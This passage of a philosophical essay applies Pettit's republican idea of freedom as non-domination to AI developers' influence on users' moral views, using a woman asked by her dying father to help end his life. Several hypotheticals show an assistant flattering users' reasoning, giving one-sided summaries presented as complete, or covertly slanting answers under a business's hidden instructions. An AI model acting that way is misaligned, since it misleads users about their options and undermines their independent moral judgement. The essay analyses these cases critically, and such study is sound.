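# Republican freedom and AI developers' influence on users' moral views

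## Who decides an assistant's moral outlook, and three complaints about it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer moral questions as well as practical ones, and their developers determine much of what they say. One of several objections philosophers can raise to that influence comes from republicanism, a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party. Republicans hold that a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if nobody ever uses that power. The questions are whether this idea explains what is troubling about developers shaping their users' moral views, and what developers would have to do to satisfy it.

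Suppose a woman's father is slowly dying of a nerve disease and wants her to help him end his life. She asks ChatGPT whether it would be wrong to do so. The assistant could reply that ending his suffering would be an act of love, or that his life is not hers to end. It could explain the law where she lives, describe how doctors, churches and disability campaigners disagree, and leave the judgment to her. Or it could avoid the subject and give her a helpline number. The response she gets depends a good deal on decisions that people at OpenAI have already made.

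OpenAI has published its decision on a similar question in its *Model Spec* (2025), a behaviour specification, which is a developer's written account of how its assistant should act. The *Model Spec* uses "Should euthanasia be legal?" as an example of a moral question on which the assistant should generally give context (laws, social norms, cultural differences) without taking a stance. But the assistant should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. The woman's question is more personal than one about legislation, but OpenAI's guidance on private decisions is similar. In one worked example, a user whose feelings have changed wonders whether things are over. OpenAI approves a reply that helps the user think it through and marks as a violation one that says yes, it's time to move on.

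So the balanced answer is also somebody's choice. Few people will disagree with OpenAI about slavery, but someone has to decide which moral questions are open and which are closed, and OpenAI makes that decision. By OpenAI's own account, refusing to discuss a polarising topic doesn't avoid the problem, because the refusal is "itself a form of agenda".

### How a developer sets the outlook

The specification is only one of the points at which a developer can influence an assistant's moral outlook. The first is the choice of training data. A language model begins by learning to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and in the process picks up how people write about death, duty and mercy. The developer chooses which text to include. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 paper, traces much of the technical difficulty of building a neutral model to this stage,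 because both the data and the people who curate them carry biases. Nobody at the company writes a view on assisted dying at this stage. The model absorbs its outlook from the text, so the developer can influence that outlook but can hardly dictate it, and replacing it means training a new model.

After that stage, a model will continue a text in almost any voice. Developers give it one consistent voice by training it on ratings. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, the developer uses their preferences to train a scoring model, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that score well. If the raters like replies that give both sides, the assistant learns to give both sides. An AI system can also do the rating by judging answers against written principles, an approach Anthropic pioneered with what it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how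 well models follow their developers' specifications, notes that Anthropic also aims to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

Anthropic reports in *Claude's Constitution* that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of what it is. Its example is a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. The company fears that the model might generalise from this rule that it is the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person in front of it. A decision about one kind of conversation may therefore affect the reply to the woman with the dying father, although nobody at the company had her question in mind.

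The behaviour specification sets the target for all this training. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, and credits one employee, the philosopher Amanda Askell, with most of the text. It also keeps more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group of staff from across the company approves the result. OpenAI invites public comments and says that many changes came from them, but only its staff approve the text. It acknowledges that what counts as "helpful and safe" is "the product of inherently value-laden decision-making", and that a more intelligent model would not remove the need for those decisions.

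A developer can rewrite a specification in an afternoon, but making a model conform to it takes longer. OpenAI usually writes its specification for behaviour up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training may lag behind the text.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, is much quicker. Whoever controls it can change it without retraining anything, and the next conversation will use the new version. It is the part of an assistant's outlook that a developer can change literally overnight, as xAI's troubles with its assistant Grok would show. Users seldom see it. OpenAI acknowledges that they may be unaware of such messages, and it lets outside businesses that build on its models add their own instructions. (Confusingly, OpenAI calls these customers "developers".) In one of its examples, a business tells the model to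 answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, and the approved reply is a flat no, followed by an argument. OpenAI notes that the user may not know that the usual objectivity is off. A firm selling a companion for carers could similarly have the woman's assistant lean either way on assisted dying, within OpenAI's other rules.

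Developers also replace the model itself. A new version takes a long time to prepare, but users receive it all at once, under the same name and in the same window. *SpecEval* cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model as a case where behaviour fell short of the developer's written promises. Those promises also change. OpenAI issued one version of its Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and another on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October text as a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and respect for human agency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults. Users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not assume they want one by guessing what they would like to hear.

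In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares the texts before and after the October revision and judges that little changed, with the basic prohibitions and the order of authority essentially as before. He notes that OpenAI removed whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it described as part of deleting guidance on style, and he objects that loving humanity is not a style. Whether or not the deletion ever alters an answer, it is a fair, if small, example of the power in question, because a company reclassified a moral disposition as a matter of style and removed it.

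### Three complaints

A critic might complain that the developer is coercing people into accepting its morality. The complaint has some basis, since OpenAI lets users override its defaults but not its hard rules, however well they argue. But coercion ordinarily involves force or threats, and the woman faces neither. If the assistant tells her that helping her father would be wrong, she can disagree, close the window and ring her brother, and nothing happens to her for ignoring it. A person can accept all of this and still be uneasy about the assistant's influence, which suggests that the unease has another source.

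The trouble may be that the assistant takes sides. If it leaned gently towards assisted dying, through what it mentioned first and which objections it left out, a Catholic would have a grievance. A humanist would have the same grievance if it leaned the other way. This complaint draws on political liberalism, which the American philosopher John Rawls set out in *Political Liberalism* (1993). *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems could count as persons in Rawls's sense, quotes the book's description of a plurality of reasonable but incompatible doctrines as "the normal result of the exercise of human reason" under free institutions. Rawls did not think that moral disagreement came mainly from ignorance or bad faith. When people are free to think, some will conclude that life is a gift they may not return and others that a person may choose when to die, and more discussion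 will not bring them all to one view.

Citizens who disagree about how to live still have to live under the same laws. Rawls's answer is public reason. When citizens decide the most basic political questions, they exercise coercive power over one another, and he thinks they owe each other reasons that do not depend on accepting one side's whole picture of life. A legislator who wants to forbid assisted dying because God forbids it must find a further argument for colleagues who do not share the faith. The same applies to a legislator who wants to allow it because of a private philosophy about which lives are worth living.

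This leads easily to the idea that assistants should be neutral, which several people have at least partly accepted. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on norms of civility in public life for standards that conversational systems might meet. These norms range from a ban on insults and threats to the stronger demand that citizens argue only from assumptions the whole population shares. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* allows that neutrality may be desirable in language models, as it is in the media, universities and government. OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models rank instructions in a fixed order. If the company trained them to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

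Rawls, however, was writing about the state. Citizens cannot opt out of the criminal law, and the police enforce it, whereas OpenAI cannot fine the woman or lock her up. A newspaper that campaigns for assisted dying doesn't violate public reason, and neither does a bishop who preaches against it, because a free society expects them to take sides. Anyone who cites Rawls to argue for neutral assistants must therefore also show that a developer's power resembles a state's in whatever respect made neutrality matter. Anthropic has a constitution, and OpenAI likens its specification to a constitution together with case law, but using the word doesn't establish that resemblance. A large audience doesn't establish it by itself either. OpenAI describes a system that interacts with hundreds of millions of people, but popes and best-selling novelists also have enormous audiences.

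A bishop's listeners, though, know that he is a bishop and roughly what he will say, and he cannot quietly change his message in every parish overnight. This difference points to a complaint about the power developers have, however they use it. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit, the best-known living defender of the republican view, illustrates this kind of power with a very old republican example, a slave with a kindly master. The master is gentle, never interferes, and is gullible enough for the slave to outwit him easily. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free in almost all of his life. The Romans thought him unfree because everything he did depended on his master's permission. Pettit adds a political case from the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the stamp tax that the American colonists hated but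 declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists objected to the declaration even though the tax was gone.

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies the example to AI. He argues that companies can shape what people think at their own discretion, while the people affected cannot hold them to account. His cases are targeted advertising and social media feeds, so the argument needs some adapting to fit an assistant that someone consults on purpose. Suppose the woman gets an excellent answer that is accurate on the law, fair to every party and free of pressure. She has no grounds to complain of coercion or partiality. A republican would still point out that the answer is fair because OpenAI currently prefers fair answers, and that OpenAI may come to prefer something else.

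OpenAI could reply that it has limited its own power. It has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and it argues that its published rules constrain it because any change to them must be explicit. This reply has some force, since the kindly master never had to publish changes to his rules. But OpenAI also interprets the promise and can revise it, so it protects the woman only as far as somebody outside the company can hold OpenAI to it.

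The comparison with slavery has more obvious weaknesses. The woman can leave, and can ask Claude the same question a minute later. A master also has power over everything a slave does, whereas a developer mostly affects what its users read and, indirectly, what they come to believe. Whether that amounts to power over their *choices* depends on what Pettit means by domination, his name for the slave's condition.

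Still, it matters in practice which complaint is right, because they call for different remedies. If the problem is partiality, a strictly neutral assistant solves it, no matter who keeps it neutral. If the problem is unchecked power, the same assistant may not solve it at all, and an openly opinionated one could be less objectionable, provided its users could see its leanings, challenge them, and have them changed.

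## What domination is in republican theory

The word "domination" goes back to the Latin *dominus*, the master of a slave. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines domination in stages, starting from a single choice. He defines a choice as a set of options that exclude one another, together cover all the possibilities, and are up to the person choosing. The woman whose dying father has asked for her help might choose between helping him, refusing, and putting off her answer. Two ways of doing the same thing count as one option unless the difference matters to her or by convention. Writing to a newspaper by letter and writing to it by email, for instance, usually count as one option.

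Somebody interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of those things. If the woman's brother locks the medicine away, he removes an option. If he makes sure that the family will shun her for helping, he replaces the option of helping, X, with a worse one, which Pettit (2024) calls X-minus in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*. Pettit treats rewards differently, because an offer she can turn down leaves X as it was and adds another option, X-plus, so it doesn't interfere with her. If a doctor tells her, falsely, that a hospice could do nothing for her father's pain, the doctor misrepresents an option. She can still do everything she could do before, but she has a wrong idea of what one of the options is. Pettit's category of misrepresentation includes manipulating how someone perceives or understands an option,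 as well as lying.

An AI assistant that only answers questions can't remove a user's options, so the case against developers will have to rest mostly on misrepresentation of those options. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would reject that case because they think only prevention, the outright removal of an option, takes freedom away. Pettit's brief reply appeals mainly to the intuition that someone who changes your options or misleads you about them leaves you less free.

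Tampering with one of your options counts as interference even if you don't want that option. Pettit takes this argument from Isaiah Berlin, the British philosopher who defended freedom as the absence of interference. If you were unfree only when someone blocked your preferred option, a prisoner could free himself by coming to enjoy prison life. So the doctor's lie interferes with the woman even if she would never have chosen the hospice.

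### From interference to domination

You dominate someone in a choice if you have the *power* to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, whether or not you use it. Pettit imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but who lets everybody say what they like at election time. The worker then has what Pettit calls latitude, but not liberty, because they can speak only with the employer's permission. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one at will.

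Earlier definitions differ from this one in ways that matter for developers. In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), Pettit says that one agent dominates another by having the capacity to interfere, at will and with impunity (without penalty), in some of the choices open to the other. Frank Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) adds dependence. People suffer domination, in his view, when they depend on a social relationship in which someone else holds arbitrary power over them, and the more they would lose by leaving, the more dependent they are. A servant with six other job offers is less dependent than a servant with none, even if their masters have identical powers.

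*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) leaves dependence out of the definition of domination. It holds that you are free in a choice to the extent that nobody has an "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. By that definition, an armed mugger who finds you alone in a park dominates you, even though you had no prior relationship with him. A user who can easily switch to another assistant looks a good deal freer on Lovett's 2010 account, which includes dependence, than on the joint one. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Pettit counts a legal right to leave, such as a spouse's right to divorce, as a protection against domination.

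All these definitions allow for degrees of domination. Pettit says it can vary with how easily and safely the powerful party could interfere, how comfortable they would feel doing so, how severe the interference could be, and whether their power comes from a lasting advantage or a moment of luck.

### Unchecked power and wrongful power

Older republican texts describe the master's power as "arbitrary", which is easily misread. Pettit distinguishes an *arbitrary power of interference*, which is a power that nothing checks, from a *power of arbitrary interference*, which is a power to interfere wrongly or without good reason. A wise master who interferes only to stop his slave from doing something disastrous may never interfere wrongly, but his power is still unchecked. Pettit means the first, and he thinks critics who confuse the two wrongly conclude that his definition of freedom includes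 a moral judgment.

The distinction is especially useful when people disagree about morality. A Catholic and a humanist who disagree about assisted dying will also disagree about what would count as wrongly steering the woman with the dying father. If domination meant a power to interfere wrongly, they would have to settle that disagreement before they could say whether OpenAI dominates her. But they can agree on whether anyone outside OpenAI can stop it from slanting her answer. Republicans still rely on values when they decide which choices deserve protection and how much protection is enough.

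If unchecked power is what dominates, interference that you control shouldn't dominate you, however much it restricts you. Pettit's example, which Simpson (2017) retells in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* before attacking the theory, is a locked alcohol cupboard. You want to drink less, so you give a friend the key and make them promise to return it only 24 hours after you ask for it. One evening you ask for it, and the friend refuses to return it until the next day. The friend has interfered, but on your terms, so you are no less free.

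If the friend instead makes you wait because you have been irritating, or because they sincerely believe it's good for you, they dominate you, even though the cupboard is still locked and the delay is the same. According to Simpson, Pettit makes no exception for good motives or even firm moral convictions, because people can act against their convictions or lose them. The friend avoids dominating you only if something outside their own will constrains them.

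If only the friend's decency backs the promise in this example, you still seem to be at the friend's mercy. You need some hold over the friend, such as being able to demand the key back for good or penalize the friend for breaking the promise. Republicans disagree about who must have this hold. Lovett and Pettit report that some insist that the person exposed to the power must control it, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by people who make common cause with that person, or by suitable laws. A regulator that restrained OpenAI on users' behalf might satisfy the second group but not fully satisfy the first.

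### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

A baker who can stop making your favourite loaf technically has unchecked power over one of your options, but nobody would call you a slave because of it. Pettit therefore distinguishes domination of a choice, which may always be somewhat bad, from domination of a *person*, which is plainly objectionable. A person is dominated when the unchecked power extends to their basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in their society. His 2026 examples include managing your own affairs, communicating, moving house and making contracts, and his 2024 chapter also names freedom of thought and religion.

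A basic liberty must be something everyone can do at the same time and still enjoy doing. Taking whatever you want doesn't qualify, because two people can't both take the same thing. Addressing an assembled audience whenever you like doesn't qualify either, because nobody would enjoy it if everyone else were talking. Making up your own mind about assisted dying easily qualifies, because it uses up nothing that anyone else needs. Pettit lists only the most general liberties because he thinks they include the specific ones. For example, a person who is free to communicate what she thinks is free to send a particular message. So freedom of thought, if it belongs on the list, should cover thinking about how to treat a dying parent. The list can also change with culture and technology, so a Roman citizen needed different liberties from someone living now.

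Complete protection of these liberties is impossible, so Pettit proposes the eyeball test for how much is enough. People are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such reasons, whatever they feel. A timid person is free even if she cringes before someone who has no power over her, and a slave is unfree even if he stares his master down. Pettit also sets aside deference with other motives, such as wanting somebody's affection or patronage.

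Pettit's underlying test is whether the woman can relate to OpenAI as someone with nothing to fear from its power, so it applies even though nobody can literally look a company in the eye. On Pettit's view, her lack of fear doesn't show that she passes, because people can live under another's power without knowing it. If they find out years later, they will rightly conclude that they were less free than they thought.

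The test is more lenient than talk of masters and slaves might suggest. Pettit sees no need to guard against trivial penalties, and he accepts that social norms, or the prospect of losing other people's esteem, may sometimes restrain the powerful enough without a law. A developer could therefore argue that concern for its reputation restrains it enough, but Pettit requires the restraint to be *manifestly* sufficient. He also does not demand equal influence. He accepts that some people will always reach a larger audience than others, but adds that freedom may require limits on who controls the mass media.

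### Who can dominate, and what they must know

A dominator need not be a single human being. For Pettit, an agent is any system that can pursue a goal fairly reliably as circumstances change, guided by its picture of them. A local council qualifies because it can work out what to do about dangerous roads this year and dangerous beaches the next. The team of lifesavers it hires also qualifies, although they only carry out ready-made plans for a few kinds of emergency. The lifesavers would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to go in the water.

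Companies readily count as agents that can dominate. Lovett and Pettit use corporations as a standard example of a group agent, held together by a hierarchy that makes decisions and by the prospect of promotion or dismissal. They add that a company can dominate people only in choices that fall within the matters it is organised to decide, whereas a master can interfere in almost anything his slave does.

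Pettit adds that a dominating agent must know about its power. He thinks someone who has the means to interfere in your liberties but doesn't know it is, strictly speaking, unable to interfere. For a company, this presumably means that the people who make its decisions must know what it could do. A developer wouldn't be dominating users in that respect if its training methods happened to shift their views on euthanasia and nobody there had noticed.

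This requirement seems to reward ignorance, since a company could avoid dominating its users by deliberately not studying its effect on them. Niko Kolodny, a critic who thinks the deeper evil is ranking as someone's inferior, objects that an agent's ignorance is hardly an external restraint on it and that the power will probably come to light anyway. Pettit grants that it probably will, but replies that this only makes domination likely in the future and doesn't mean it exists now. His reply is consistent, but it may not reassure the users.

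### Does unused power matter in itself?

Carter and Kramer have a more basic disagreement with Pettit, which Goldwater describes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. On their view, how unfree you are depends on how likely somebody is to interfere with you, which varies with the facts of each case. Pettit holds that slavery by its nature makes a person unfree, however unlikely interference is. If Carter and Kramer are right, a developer's unused power over its users' moral views matters only for its likely effects. A one-in-a-thousand chance that OpenAI will slant its answers about assisted dying would then be a small problem.

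Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans ignore probability. They want to know how probable it is that you will be left alone *supposing that* the other party wants to interfere. The chance of interference is roughly a product:

P(interference) = P(the other party wants to) × P(it succeeds, given that it wants to)

Suppose a kindly master has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to interfere with you this year and would certainly succeed if he tried. A hostile neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of wanting to, but the police would stop him 98 times in 100. The overall risk of interference is 1 per cent in both cases, so if freedom depends on that risk, you are equally free with respect to both men. A republican will say that the master dominates you and the neighbour hardly does, because only the neighbour faces a real obstacle.

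Pettit's best argument for giving the second factor this special importance concerns flattery. If a low risk of interference made you free, a slave could make himself freer by keeping his master in a good mood. Pettit denies that anyone can become free by "cozying up to the powerful" (quoted in Simpson). His argument resembles Berlin's about the prisoner, except that the master's wishes change instead of the prisoner's.

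Carter and Kramer answer that flattery gives the slave less freedom than Pettit supposes. As Pettit reports, defenders of the prevention view look at a person's *overall* freedom, which includes the ability to do one thing while escaping another. The flattering slave still can't be rude to his master *and* escape punishment, just as he couldn't before he began to flatter. This answer seems to account for most of what is troubling about ordinary masters.

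If a master's goodwill really is unconditional, Pettit can only insist that the likelihood of interference and the power to interfere are separate grounds for concern, and that the second remains however unlikely interference becomes. This argument is unlikely to persuade people who don't already share that intuition. In practice, Pettit and his critics Carter and Kramer will often object to the same companies, since a company's managers and incentives can change within a year and its goodwill is seldom unconditional. Their views diverge as a developer builds a record of good behaviour, which weakens Carter's and Kramer's objection but not Pettit's.

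### Does everybody dominate everybody?

Simpson objects that the definition is far too broad. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. None of them is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, since only their goodwill stops them from joining forces, and Pettit has said that goodwill isn't a check. Simpson also describes a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well. The other villagers have all sincerely rejected caste, and he no longer worries about them, but they could change their minds and attack him together. Anyone who lives among other people faces the same possibility, including presidents and generals, so nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense.

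Republicans can't easily reply that unorganised groups have no real power, because they rely on one such group, the people, to stop the state from dominating everyone. Simpson argues that this creates a dilemma. Either the people have no power to resist the state, and it dominates them, or they have that power and dominate each individual, because they could turn it on anyone. Kolodny similarly objects that if you are unfree whenever others could join together against you, you can never escape domination.

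Pettit answers both critics by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you if it wants to, you are under its power now. If it is only possible *that* such an agent will come into being, or that an existing one will gain the means to interfere, nobody dominates you yet, but there is a risk that warrants worry in proportion to its likelihood.

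Lovett and Pettit give the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people living nearby could overpower her. But even if two of them wanted to, they couldn't act as a pair unless each knew that the other was willing, both knew that they knew it, and they shared a plan, such as a time and a place. In a reasonably healthy society they are unlikely to find out about each other, because sounding out a stranger about an assault is dangerous. By contrast, when a Black customer walked into a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century, everyone there knew that if one of them told him to leave, the rest would back it up. The white customers dominated him even if none of them did anything.

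Lovett and Pettit escape Simpson's dilemma in the same way. In a working democracy, people know that others will support them in resisting an abusive government, but they have no such understanding that others would support them in attacking a jogger.

The reply succeeds against the claim that everyone is always unfree. But if two of the three masters need only exchange a word to become a team, the slave has every reason to flatter them. Lovett and Pettit admit this, but say that the slave is responding to the probability that a dominating team will form, and that none exists yet. It seems odd for his freedom to depend on whether two masters have talked. It is also odd for Lovett and Pettit to rely so heavily on probability here after Pettit refused to let it settle the case of the kindly master.

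The ubiquity objection does little to defend developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they are already organised agents with managers who take decisions. But under Pettit's distinction, a company that might one day learn how to shift its users' moral views doesn't dominate anyone in that respect today, so a critic has to show that the company can already shift those views.

### The argument against developers

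Applied to companies that train AI assistants, the republican argument runs as follows:

1. Forming and revising one's moral views is a basic liberty.
2. Some ways of shaping those views are interference.
3. Developers have the capacity to shape users' views in those ways, and know that they have it.
4. That capacity is unchecked.
5. An unchecked capacity to interfere in a basic liberty is objectionable even if its holder never uses it.

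So developers owe their users constraints on that capacity.

Pettit counts freedom of thought among the basic liberties, which supports the first premise but fits poorly with his definition of a choice. He defines options as things a person can bring about or not as she wishes, and the woman can't simply decide to believe that helping her father would be right. She can decide whether to read further, whom to ask and whether to think again, so the premise is easiest to defend if it refers to those activities. The next three premises can't be settled by definition, because they are partly about what assistants do to people and what constrains their developers. Carter and Kramer reject the fifth premise.

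Even with all five in place, the conclusion needs another step. Pettit directs complaints about domination first to the state, which makes the laws and can change them, and he warns against assuming that somebody is always to blame. His theory supports a duty on OpenAI or Anthropic only if we add that whoever holds such a power, and could submit it to outside checks, ought to do so. That seems a reasonable addition. But a developer couldn't meet the duty just by resolving to behave well, any more than the friend with the key could.

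## Whether changing someone's moral views counts as interference

A developer can interfere with the woman's thinking about her father only by misrepresenting something to her. For Pettit, misrepresentation can include manipulation as well as lying, but it doesn't include offering reasons, and most answers to moral questions fall somewhere between lying and offering reasons.

People dispute the moral claims themselves, so making a mistaken one can't by itself count as misrepresenting an option. Otherwise the Catholic and the humanist would again have to settle the ethics of assisted dying before they could tell whether OpenAI had interfered. Republicans would do better to apply the definition only to things that people can check without agreeing about morality. These include the facts about an option, the arguments and opinions that exist about it, and the kind of answer the user is getting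 (a full survey or a selection, advice or advocacy). On this reading, a developer can interfere by misrepresenting these things even when the moral view it promotes is correct, and it can argue openly for an appalling view without interfering.

Misrepresentation doesn't require a false statement. Capasso, in *Manipulation as digital invasion* (2022), argues that manipulators can use true statements and sound arguments while omitting something relevant or overwhelming people with information. The person comes to see her options differently but is unsure how or why her view changed. Capasso borrows Pettit's phrase for this, "forming your will in the dark".

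Whether an act counts as interference also depends on intention. Hamilton quotes an early formulation by Pettit, in which interference is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's situation of choice. If you take a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro several stops before she boards, you spoil her plan, but you do her no injustice. With an assistant, the relevant intentions are the developer's. The six cases below assume that the developer knows what its assistant is doing. This is often untrue, and the last part of the section drops the assumption.

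### Six kinds of answer

Suppose first that the assistant argues openly. It tells the woman that it thinks she should refuse, explains why, and mentions that many thoughtful people disagree. She knows that the assistant is trying to persuade her and she can argue back, so this isn't interference, even if she changes her mind because the argument is merely eloquent rather than good. The setting matters, though. The same paragraph would be misrepresentation if a firm that sells software to carers had instructed the assistant to argue against assisted dying and the woman took the result for impartial advice.

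A one-sided summary that the assistant presents as complete is the clearest case of interference. A user asks for the main arguments on both sides and gets five careful paragraphs in favour and one sentence about religious belief against. Every statement is true, but the answer gives a false impression of the debate, and she reasonably stops looking. The developer could fix this by having the same text labelled "the case for", which would make it open argument. Capasso takes from Pettit the term "false positives" for partisan schemes falsely presented as having the support of public reason, and a slanted summary presented as a survey works in much the same way. She is reading about the debate to find out what helping her father would involve, and some of the missing arguments are about that. This is a reply to a strict reader who objects that the summary misrepresents a debate but doesn't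 affect her options.

Leaving out a single consideration is harder to judge, because every answer leaves out most of what could be said. If the assistant doesn't mention that helping him could be a crime where she lives, she misunderstands what one of her options could lead to. A developer that arranged this omission has interfered just as much as the doctor who lied about the hospice. If the assistant skips a minor argument from a medieval theologian, nobody has interfered with her. In cases between these two, whether the omission is interference depends on the reason for it. The developer interferes if it cuts a point because that point might change her mind, but not if it does so to keep answers short.

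One workable test is whether the developer could tell a user what it left out, and why, without defeating its own purpose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, use a similar principle from Rawls, which forbids institutions to adopt policies they would be unwilling to defend in public. Capasso reports the objection that institutions and companies happily defend their conduct in public, whatever its consequences. The first test is narrower and partly avoids this objection, because a company's willingness to defend its influence doesn't affect whether that influence would still work on a user who knew about it.

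Republicans usually worry about slaves flattering their masters, but here the powerful company's product flatters the user. The woman writes that helping her father would be an act of love, and the assistant replies that she has seen the matter with unusual clarity. Praise resembles a reward, which Pettit doesn't count as interference. But if she asked whether her reasoning holds up, she will take the praise as an assessment. If the developer has built the assistant to approve of whatever users think, that assessment is false and the flattery is interference. This is so even though she keeps her original view, because freedom to form moral views includes freedom to revise them. Warmth alone doesn't interfere in this way, because an assistant that is kind to her about her father's illness without assessing her argument tells her nothing false about that argument.

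Now suppose she is writing to her brother, and a writing tool offers to finish her sentences. After "I can't bear to see him" it suggests "robbed of his dignity", which already favours one side. She can ignore the suggestion, so the tool hasn't removed any of her options. Capasso reports that Pettit thinks a related device, a rule presuming consent to organ donation unless people opt out, isn't manipulation, because it conveys information and doesn't distort the options people value.

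But a writing tool, unlike a donor register, is presented as guessing what she was about to write. If the developer has tilted the guesses towards one moral vocabulary, the tool misrepresents her likely thoughts to her, and she may adopt the suggestions as her own. Deliberately tilted suggestions are therefore interference, even though each one is tiny. Suggestions that follow how most people write are not interference, even if they are slanted, because the tool is then doing roughly what it appears to do.

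Tone is the hardest case for Pettit's definition. An assistant might always discuss assisted dying as one medical choice among others, in the same even voice it uses for hip replacements, without saying anything false or hiding any argument. It wouldn't be addressing a particular choice, since most of its users have no such decision to make. After some years, opposition to assisted dying might come to seem eccentric. The tone would be interference under Pettit's definition only if it misrepresented what other people think, for example by suggesting that hardly anyone still objects. A developer couldn't avoid the problem by choosing another tone, because a hushed, troubled voice would make opposition seem normal.

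### Is a moral view something a person chooses?

These verdicts treat the woman as someone choosing what to do, with an assistant describing her options. But the complaint against developers is about her moral views, which she can't simply choose. Republicans can reply that a slanted summary still interferes with her choices about how to inquire, by making further reading seem pointless.

This reply covers a good deal, but it leaves out how her values help determine her options. Pettit counts options partly by which differences matter to her. For a woman with no religion, helping her father to die before a priest visits and helping him afterwards might be a single option. If months of conversation with an assistant bring her to care about last rites, they become two. The assistant has then changed her options by changing her values, though it may not have misrepresented either option.

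Pettit wrote about the person who chooses in an earlier book, *A Theory of Freedom* (2001). There he equates being free with being fit to be held responsible, and he explains this fitness by what he calls *discursive control*. It requires both an ability to reason and relationships in which other people treat you as worth reasoning with and don't dominate you in the discussion.

The book also deals with a puzzle about views that nobody chose. If the woman is responsible for an act only when she is responsible for the beliefs and desires that led to it, she must also be responsible for the habits of mind that led to those, and so on without end. Pettit answers that responsibility doesn't have to come from any earlier event. The woman can be responsible for a belief, however she came by it, because she is the type of person who responds to reasons.

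This suggests a better version of the premise that forming one's moral views is a basic liberty. A person's moral view can be her own even if she didn't choose it. The liberty should protect her capacity to respond to reasons and her standing as someone whom others address with reasons. Arguing with her openly respects both. A slanted summary withholds some reasons she could have responded to, while automatic praise treats her as a customer to keep happy.

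Pettit's equation of freedom with responsibility is less helpful to critics of developers. Suppose a user reads a slanted AI summary on assisted dying and then helps her father to die. Most people would still hold her responsible, since she is a sane adult who could have looked further. If being free means being fit to be held responsible, she acted freely, and it is hard to say how the developer reduced her freedom.

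A reviewer of *A Theory of Freedom* argues more generally that people can be responsible for what they do without being fully free. We stop holding people responsible only when they are extremely divided in mind or heart, but we doubt that their actions are fully their own when they are much less divided. The reviewer thinks Pettit gives too little argument for starting from responsibility. Republicans can stop equating freedom with responsibility, however, and still keep the capacity to respond to reasons in their account of freedom.

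The same reviewer points out that whether someone becomes responsive to reasons depends on constitution and training, which are matters of luck. An adult user has mostly acquired the ability to respond to reasons already, so a few slanted answers will deprive her of reasons without damaging that ability. A child who grows up taking moral questions to an assistant is still developing it, so a developer's influence could affect the ability itself.

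In *Toward a Critique of Neo-Republican Reason*, Farrell (2022) argues more radically that Pettit's theory can't account for one form of domination, because Pettit takes for granted the norms about what counts as a reason. You can exercise discursive control only if other people recognise you as able to reason. Farrell argues that this recognition depends on those norms, and that they have long excluded people by race and sex. They determine which speech people hear as argument and which they dismiss as noise, before any discussion starts.

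The same point applies to an assistant, which might include both cases in its answer but present the one from patient choice as an argument and the one from the sanctity of life as something that some people believe. The developer's training would have settled this before the woman typed her question. If the developer knew, this would be a subtle version of the one-sided summary. Farrell goes further and concludes that the political drawbacks of any general theory of the reasoning subject are too great. That conclusion is hard to use as guidance, because an assistant has to treat some things as reasons and not others, and a critic who objects to every such distinction can't tell a fair one from an unfair one.

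### Three ways to widen the theory

Several writers have extended the republican account to cover influence on norms and beliefs. They then have to explain why parents, teachers and novelists don't dominate everyone they influence.

Capasso makes the smallest change. She distinguishes manipulation as a practice from what she calls, using Pettit's word, an *invasion*, which is manipulation that the people on the receiving end don't control. Her subject is digital nudges, design features that steer users without forbidding anything. A nudge is an invasion if it meets at least one of four tests:

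- it doesn't follow the user's interests;
- it turns options she values into distorted ones;
- it exposes her to uncontrolled misrepresentation;
- it leaves her no way to check and counter it.

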